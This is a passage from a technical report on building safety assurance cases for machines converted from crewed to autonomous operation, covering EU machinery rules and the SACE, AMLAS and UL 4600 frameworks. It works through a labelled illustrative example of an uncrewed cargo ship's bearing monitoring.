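The duties depend on whether the conversion is a "substantial modification". This is a physical or digital change to a machine already on the market or in use, which its manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and which creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. In addition, the hazard or risk must require one of two things:

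- new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the existing safety control system
- extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough

Suppose an outside company converts an excavator to dig without an operator. The machine may now swing its bucket into a worker the operator would have seen. To prevent this, the company adds person-detecting sensors and connects them to the controls that stop the swing. The conversion creates a new hazard and requires a change to the safety control system, so it is a substantial modification.

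The company then counts as the manufacturer of the converted excavator. It has to assess the risks, compile the technical documentation, carry out a conformity assessment, and declare "on its sole responsibility" that the machine complies. It also has to keep the documentation for at least ten years. If the excavator is part of a larger assembly and the change affects only the excavator's safety, these duties cover only the excavator.

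A converter might argue that it avoids these duties by putting a robot in the seat and leaving the safety control system untouched. That argument looks weak, because the definition depends on what the new hazard requires, regardless of what the converter installs. A kit that the original manufacturer planned for falls outside the definition, but the manufacturer should have considered the change in its own risk assessment.

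For most machines, the converter can do the conformity assessment itself, whereas in aviation the FAA must accept the evidence for a major change before it issues a certificate. A machine's assessment must involve an outside body if machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function. It is debatable whether that wording covers a neural network that stops learning before delivery, which matters a great deal for camera systems that detect people.

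The July 2026 amendment moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery out of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission must write them into the Machinery Regulation by August 2, 2028. That regulation also applies in Northern Ireland. The UK government expects few current machines to count as high-risk, according to the Northern Ireland Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026).

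The regulation also requires autonomous mobile machines to work in an enclosed zone with protection around its edge, detect people, animals and other obstacles, or do both, depending on the risk assessment. If a machine needs a supervisor, that person may remotely stop it, start it or move it to a safe position, but only while able to see its movements and working area, directly or through cameras. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

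Steering may be the hardest requirement for a converter to meet. The driver of a crewed machine must still be able to steer it to a stop if power assistance is lost, but on an autonomous machine, a failure in the steering system must not affect safety. An old excavator or dump truck may meet the crewed requirement only with a driver at the wheel, so the converter must either provide a second way to steer or show that the machine can always stop safely without steering.

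The regulation excludes aircraft, seagoing ships, trains and most road vehicles, which have their own rules. It also excludes farm tractors covered by separate EU approval, so a tractor conversion may follow a different legal route from an excavator conversion, even if both use the same cameras and software.

### Public roads, open sea and shared airspace

Site control works best when one owner decides who enters, what they carry and when work stops. Outside a mine, the machine's owner controls only some of these things.

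| Condition | Mine | Public road | Open sea | Shared airspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone controls who enters | The owner | Hardly anyone | No one | Controllers, in some areas |
| Others nearby carry transponders | The owner can insist | Rarely | Most large ships, few small boats | Depends on the area |
| Stopping is safe | Usually | Not in a traffic lane | Often, if there is room to drift | Not for an aeroplane |
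| Work can pause in bad weather | Yes | Yes, if there is somewhere to park | Mainly before sailing | Mainly before take-off |

A road haulier can choose a few motorway routes, survey them and keep the trucks parked in heavy rain. This removes many difficult situations, but a pedestrian may still be standing beside a broken-down car, or another driver may cut in. The truck has to handle those situations, which is why the ASIL ratings of road trucks depend so heavily on how controllable each failure is.

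At sea, an owner can avoid crowded waters and bad weather to some extent, and can slow the ship before it enters a strait. But many fishing boats and yachts carry no transponder, so the ship still needs to detect vessels without one. Ports are more like mines, because a harbour authority can direct traffic and temporarily close a channel.

Controlled airspace is like a mine in that controllers decide who enters and keep aircraft apart. Outside it, a glider may appear without a transponder or a radio call. The greater difficulty is that an aeroplane cannot respond to uncertainty by stopping, as industrial machines usually do. Operators can still control the site for some work, such as crop spraying by converted helicopters.

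Moving a converted machine off its site therefore weakens the safety evidence as well as the protection. The driving record from Roy Hill reflects both the trucks and the site, much as the old service record reflected both the machine and its crew. For a public road, a converter could reuse the Roy Hill evidence about actuators and brakes under similar loads, but very little of the evidence about collisions.

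## How should the assurance case for a converted machine be built?

The assurance case for a converted machine has to join old evidence about the machine, new evidence about its software and sensors, and an argument about everything the crew used to do. None of the main published frameworks starts from a machine that once had a crew, but a converter can combine parts of them into a seven-step method. The order matters because each step uses the results of earlier ones.

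### Seven steps

1. Fix the new use and its limits. These include the place, weather, traffic, speed and people nearby. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* explains that this description has to be more complete when nobody may be there to handle the unexpected, although a full description of an open environment may be unattainable. The machine should be able to detect each limit. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, give the example of a car that uses its automatic wipers' sensor to judge whether the rain is too heavy. The owner and regulator also have to agree how much harm is acceptable. Twomey (2025), in *Socio-Technical Considerations for the Maritime Autonomous Infrastructure*, a doctoral thesis, contrasts a 4.5-metre survey boat, which divers could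 recover if it sank, with a container ship that might sink in a port entrance.

2. List every crew function, written or not. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a report for NASA, sorted the requirements for automation that takes over part of a two-pilot crew's work into eleven groups, which include monitoring instruments, troubleshooting and talking to controllers. Such headings are a useful start, but "monitors the engine" is too broad to assign to anything. The team has to split it into what the person noticed, decided and did.

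3. Assign each function to a system, a remote person, a procedure or nobody. A remote person counts only if that person will have the information, the time and a means to act. A procedure might be a technician's inspection before each departure. "Nobody" can be the right answer, as with adjusting the cab heater, but the team should give a reason so that a reviewer can tell a decision from an oversight.

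4. Repeat the hazard analysis with the new assignments. The team ranks the old failures again and adds the hazards that the conversion creates. On a crewed ship, in one of Twomey's examples, an engineer isolates a pump by hand before working on it. After a conversion, software or a distant operator might start that pump, so a visiting technician needs a way to confirm on the spot that it cannot start. The team should also compare what is really there with what the system has detected, as Hawkins and colleagues do for each decision. A robot's decision to keep going is safe if its path is clear, but dangerous if it has missed an object.

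5. Sort the old evidence into reusable, reusable with conditions, and void. For example, an unmodified hull's strength calculations may be reusable, a brake test reusable only up to the tested weight, and an emergency drill for the old crew void. Certificates need closer reading, because the classification societies themselves state that theirs do not guarantee safety. Twomey advises checking each certificate against the specific claim it is meant to support.

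6. Argue separately for the interface, the autonomous function and the fallback. For the interface, the team has to show that commands reach the old controls and that correct readings come back. For the autonomous function, it has to show safe decisions within the agreed limits. For the fallback, it has to show that the machine reaches a safe condition when the interface or the function fails, so this argument cannot assume that either is working. Separate arguments also make it easier to spot shared parts, such as a battery.

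7. Name the assumptions that must stay true in service, and the event that reopens each. "The operator will monitor performance" is too vague to act on. A usable entry gives the assumption, the measurement, the limit and the person who has to respond.

### A worked example: the engineer's daily round

This example and its figures are invented for illustration. A small cargo ship has one propeller, with three bearings supporting its shaft. For 15 years, an engineer walked through the engine room once a day and felt each bearing housing by hand to check for overheating. The owner now wants to sail the ship along the coast with nobody aboard and have technicians visit it in port.

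The old duty list covers this work in one line, "check shaft bearings". The team splits that line into six functions and assigns each one.

| What the engineer did | Who or what does it after the conversion |
|---|---|
| Felt a hot housing | Two temperature sensors on each bearing |
| Heard or felt roughness | A vibration sensor on each bearing |
| Saw an oil leak | An oil-level sensor on each bearing |
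| Decided whether to slow the engine | Software, though a shore engineer can act sooner |
| Topped up the oil | A technician in port |
| Noticed other trouble on the way, such as a loose pipe | Nobody at sea, a technician in port |

The claim is that the ship, on the approved route with nobody aboard, will slow its shaft before an overheating bearing seizes, but only where slowing down is safe.

The argument depends on time. In a bench test, a bearing without oil heated by 2 °C a minute at full speed and stopped heating at low speed. The alarm sounds at 70 °C, and damage begins at 100 °C, so the ship has:

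(100 − 70) ÷ 2 = 15 minutes

The software needs one minute to confirm the alarm, and the engine needs two to slow down. However, the repeated hazard analysis found a new danger. The route includes a narrow channel that takes up to ten minutes to clear, and a ship that slows there may steer too poorly to stay in it. The software therefore waits until the ship has left the channel:

1 + 10 + 2 = 13 minutes

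That leaves a margin of two minutes. The shore engineer can slow the ship earlier, but the argument does not rely on this because the data link may be down.

For the interface, the team has to show that the sensors measure the bearings and that the engine slows when commanded. A sensor that has come loose would measure the air temperature and make a failing bearing look cool, so the software checks that every reading rises after departure, as it does on a working bearing. For the autonomous function, the team has to show that the software detects a failing bearing without raising so many false alarms that the ship keeps slowing down. If the shaft seizes anyway, the fallback is for the ship to anchor or drift until a tug arrives. The anchor release has a separate battery in case the fault has also cut the main power.

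The assurance case can reuse some evidence from the ship's existing file, starting with the calculations of the shaft's strength and alignment. It can also reuse the bearing maker's temperature limit if the ship keeps the same oil and maximum speed. The owner's record of 75,000 hours at sea without a seized bearing cannot be used as evidence for a ship without engineers, because it does not show how often engineers prevented a failure. The maintenance log is more useful because it records six bearing faults that engineers caught, four because the housing was hot, one because oil was leaking and one because of an unusual noise. Temperature sensors alone might have caught the last two too late, so the conversion also includes oil and vibration sensors.

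The team then needs new tests. Technicians heat the housings, loosen sensors and cut power supplies, and they time the response. For six months, the ship also sails with an engineer who continues the daily rounds and writes down each finding before looking at the sensor readings. That trial covers about 2,500 hours. At the logged rate, the expected number of bearing faults is:

6 ÷ 75,000 × 2,500 = 0.2

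The chance of seeing no failing bearings during the trial is e^(−0.2), or about 82%. The trial can reveal false alarms and things that only the engineer notices, but it will probably not show whether the system detects a failing bearing, so the deliberate faults are needed to test that.

The strongest doubt concerns faults that engineers fixed and never recorded. The new system is clearly better at catching fast failures. A bearing that loses its oil goes from a normal 55 °C to damage in 22.5 minutes, and a daily round would fall within that period less than 2% of the time. The engineer's advantage was in slow faults and odd signs. Suppose the tests suggest that the new system would miss one in 20 faults of the kinds in the log. It would then miss a fault at a rate of:

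6 × 0.05 ÷ 75,000 = 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

That is once in 250,000 hours, or 50 years at 5,000 hours a year. If engineers also fixed just one unrecorded fault of a kind that no sensor detects, the rate becomes:

(0.3 + 1) ÷ 75,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

That is once in less than 12 years, so one forgotten repair matters more than all the known sensor weaknesses. The team can reduce the doubt by interviewing former engineers and examining worn parts from past refits, but cannot remove it.

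The remaining risk is that the ship loses its only propeller without warning, perhaps once in 12 to 50 years, or more often if several repairs went unrecorded. The owner and flag state might accept this risk because the ship can anchor or wait for a tug anywhere on its route, but that reason would not apply to an ocean crossing.

Finally, the team lists what has to stay true.

| Assumption | What the operator checks | What reopens the case |
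|---|---|---|
| Damage takes at least 15 minutes after the alarm | The fastest temperature rise on each voyage | A rise above 2 °C a minute, or a new oil or bearing type |
| The sensors touch the housings | The rise in each reading after departure | A flat reading, or any work on a bearing |
| The ship clears the channel in ten minutes | The time of each passage | A slower passage, or a lower speed limit |
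| The sensors cover the signs that engineers used | Faults that technicians find in port | Any bearing fault that a technician finds first |
| The ship can anchor or wait for a tug | The route and the tug contract | A new route, or the loss of the tug |

*ACCESS* (2024), which uses an underwater vehicle as its case study, argues for moving some safety assurance from development into operation. On the cargo ship, software could check the first three assumptions after every voyage, but people would have to check the other two.

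### What SACE, AMLAS and UL 4600 contribute

SACE, from the University of York, is the most useful of the three for setting limits and analysing decisions. It has eight stages, from describing the operating context to verifying the finished system. Each stage ends with an argument pattern that the team fills in with its own evidence.

One stage helps with the fallback argument by covering what happens when a machine leaves its limits. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a ship navigates itself only where the channel is wide enough. It might keep control after the channel becomes too narrow, or hand over in a wide channel to a crew that is not ready. The team therefore has to analyse the crossing of a limit as well as the conditions on either side.

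SACE has gaps that matter for a conversion. It relies on an ordinary safety process running alongside it, takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, and covers only work done before the machine enters service. It mentions legacy components briefly, in a note about parts that cannot fully meet their safety requirements. Engineers may have to change the design around such a part and redefine its requirements. This advice is sound for a part such as an old brake valve, but it does not help a team find the work the crew did that was never written down, or decide how much weight to give an old service record.

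*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), provides a process for building evidence about a component that learns from data, such as a camera system that detects people, while engineers develop it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to emergency braking for pedestrians, reports that the method's six stages produce 34 pieces of safety evidence. The component's assurance case then fits inside a SACE case for the whole system, according to the University of York's *New system-level guidance on assuring the safety of autonomous systems published* (2022).

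However, AMLAS takes the machine's safety requirements as an input, and on a conversion these depend on the old hardware. For example, the distance at which a camera system must detect a person depends on how quickly the existing brakes can stop the truck. A team that guessed the stopping distance could complete all six stages and show only that the component meets the wrong requirement. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that AMLAS is also based on offline supervised learning, in which the component learns from labelled examples before release. A component that keeps learning in service would need further assurance.

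UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, is most useful for guarding against omissions. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), required a safety case based on explicit claims and gave long lists of topics to consider, with light road vehicles as the main example. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) reports that trucks were added later. Underwriters Laboratories describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for a complete safety case and expects teams to add their own topics.

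The scope of UL 4600, as published by GlobalSpec, allows conformance with other standards, including ISO 26262, to contribute to the case. This helps a converter reuse old evidence, but it is risky because an old ISO 26262 rating may have relied on the driver. A UL training course on the standard covers legacy components together with off-the-shelf ones. The standard is for products that operate without human supervision, so it fits less well when a conversion keeps a pilot or driver in the seat.

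### Carrying the frameworks to ships

Shipping has less of the foundation that these frameworks need. Twomey writes that the industry's system safety processes are fragmented or do not exist, which is a problem for SACE. Twomey also writes that the requirements AMLAS needs are hard to derive for a ship, its shore centre and its data link as a whole. University of York's *autonomous maritime safety* reports that unfamiliarity with goal-based standards has delayed approvals even for trials. York and DNV have begun a joint project to write guidance for maritime autonomy.

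Twomey proposes modelling the ship, the shore centre, the data link and the port services as one system, with added layers of protection to make up for the missing crew. In one example, a remote operator controls the ship's navigation lights. If the link fails, the operator can no longer steer clear of other vessels or change the lights to warn them. An analysis of the lamps alone would not reveal this hazard, because the lamps still work. The ship should automatically switch on its "not under command" lights once the link has been down for a set time.

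This model comes closest to what a conversion needs because it compares crewed and crewless versions of the same task. Twomey applied it on paper to the lights, anchoring, a fire in a shore centre and the loss of situational awareness, and experts reviewed the work. That can show whether the model finds omissions, but not whether ships approved with it would have fewer accidents.

### Taking the crew off in stages

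An owner can keep the crew aboard at first, then move control to a remote operator, and finally end live supervision. Twomey proposes updating the assurance case at each step of a project, with separate versions for the concept, the demonstration and entry into service. Each stage provides evidence about the next only if the team records what people contributed.

By running the machine with a crew aboard, the owner learns how the new equipment performs in real weather, vibration and traffic. But the crew can improve the results without anyone noticing, by tightening a joint or switching the system off before a difficult stretch.

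The team can learn more from this stage by classifying every unplanned action the crew takes according to whether a remote operator could have taken it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the crew takes 40 such actions in 10,000 hours. A remote operator could have taken 30 of them, eight needed someone on board, and the team cannot classify the other two. The team has to find another solution for those last ten before the crew leaves, or about once every 1,000 hours the ship will face a problem that nobody can deal with.

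A team needs some evidence that the software is safe before testing it with a crew on board, because the crew may not regain control quickly enough if the software fails. Hawkins and colleagues mention experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering after taking over an automated car.

Once everyone has left the ship, the team gets its first record of how the machinery runs with no one aboard to touch it, but the remote operator still supplies judgement. To prepare for the last stage, the team can compare the operator's decisions with what the software would have done, and deliberately cut the link in a safe area. A successful one-hour test is weak evidence about a two-day loss of contact. If the operator never intervened, the team also has to find out whether there were no problems or the operator missed them.

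Twomey recommends setting the acceptance criteria for each stage in advance. An owner who has already told the crew when they will leave has a strong reason to judge the results good enough. The team should also decide in advance what would require the crew to return, and keep the cabins, controls and trained people needed for that.

### Who owns the case?

The original maker, the converter and the operator may each hold part of the argument. On the cargo ship, the bearing maker knows the temperature at which damage begins, the converter knows how the alarm works, and the operator buys the oil. If the operator switches to a cheaper oil, a failing bearing may heat faster than 2 °C a minute, leaving the ship less than 15 minutes. This could happen with the same bearing and software, even if the oil meets the engine maker's specification.

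Twomey calls for a single case but leaves open whether the owner, designer, shipyard or an outside firm should maintain it. The operator has the strongest claim to maintain it, because it decides where the machine works and is usually the first to learn of a change. McDermid and Parsons (2023) explain in *Introducing Autonomous Systems into Operations* that introducing autonomy requires changes to the local safety management system anyway, for example because staff may get too close to the new machine. But a small ferry company or farm may have nobody who can assess the software.

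A sensible division is for the operator to own the whole case, the converter to maintain the part about the new system and its interface, and the original maker to supply evidence about the old machine. Their contracts should require each to report changes that affect the others' assumptions. These contracts do not override the law, so a converter that counts as the manufacturer under EU machinery rules still has the manufacturer's duties.

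Commercial secrecy can undermine this arrangement. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, a developer does not have to reveal the technical content of its safety case to anyone outside the company. An operator that receives only a conformance report cannot tell what to monitor. The operator needs at least the full list of limits and assumptions, and an independent assessor should be able to see the rest in confidence.

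The converter may also close while the machine is still in use. Twomey notes that ships typically last about 30 years, while companies and technologies in automated driving can appear and disappear within a few. The contract should specify who receives the documents and source code if the converter closes. If nobody can maintain the software, the operator may have to return to crewed operation or retire the machine.

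A change of staff can matter as much as a change of equipment. Twomey recalls that P&O Ferries replaced a ferry's entire crew in March 2022, and that the British authorities detained the ship over problems with its documents, crew familiarisation and emergency equipment. A change of remote operating team should likewise prompt a review of the parts of the assurance case that rely on the old team's training.

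### Can the case become paperwork?

The main objection to assurance cases is that they encourage confirmation bias. A team that has to show a ship is acceptably safe will look for evidence that it is, and a long, tidy document can make a weak argument look thorough. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this bias among the published criticisms, along with a lack of guidance on building effective arguments and a failure to capture uncertainty.

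Conversions are especially prone to this bias because the owner already has a machine that works and people who trust it. Twomey warns that a product's long use on crewed ships can create unfounded confidence in how it will perform without a crew. The cargo ship's record of 75,000 hours without a seized bearing is accurate and would look impressive in an assurance case for the converted ship, but it does not support that case.

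Independent review is the usual safeguard for an assurance case. For high-risk systems, Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the design reviewers may have to come from a different organisation. Under UL 4600, however, the assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team make the substantive technical assessment, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions*. Such an audit could catch a missing section about fire. It might still pass a claim about a bearing that rests on an incomplete maintenance log, because the claim would link to a document. A conversion therefore also needs a reviewer who knows the crewed machine and can read the original logs, such as a retired chief engineer from a similar ship. The regulator, rather than the converter, should approve the choice of reviewer, since a reviewer who depends on the converter for future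 work has a reason to be lenient.

The other answer is to record doubts in the case itself. Twomey cites guidance from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional group, that authors should look for evidence against a claim as vigorously as for it. Hawkins and colleagues mark the points in an argument where the team must separately justify its confidence, for example that the list of hazards is complete.

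Recording a doubt helps only if somebody has to resolve it. Each entry should name the person who will investigate, the finding that would confirm the doubt, and what the company will then change. A reviewer can check whether any doubt has altered the design, the route or the schedule. In the bearing example, the team added sensors because of two lines in a maintenance log, and it changed when the ship slows down because of a worry about the channel. If nothing changed during an entire conversion, the reviewer should ask to see which doubts the team investigated and how.
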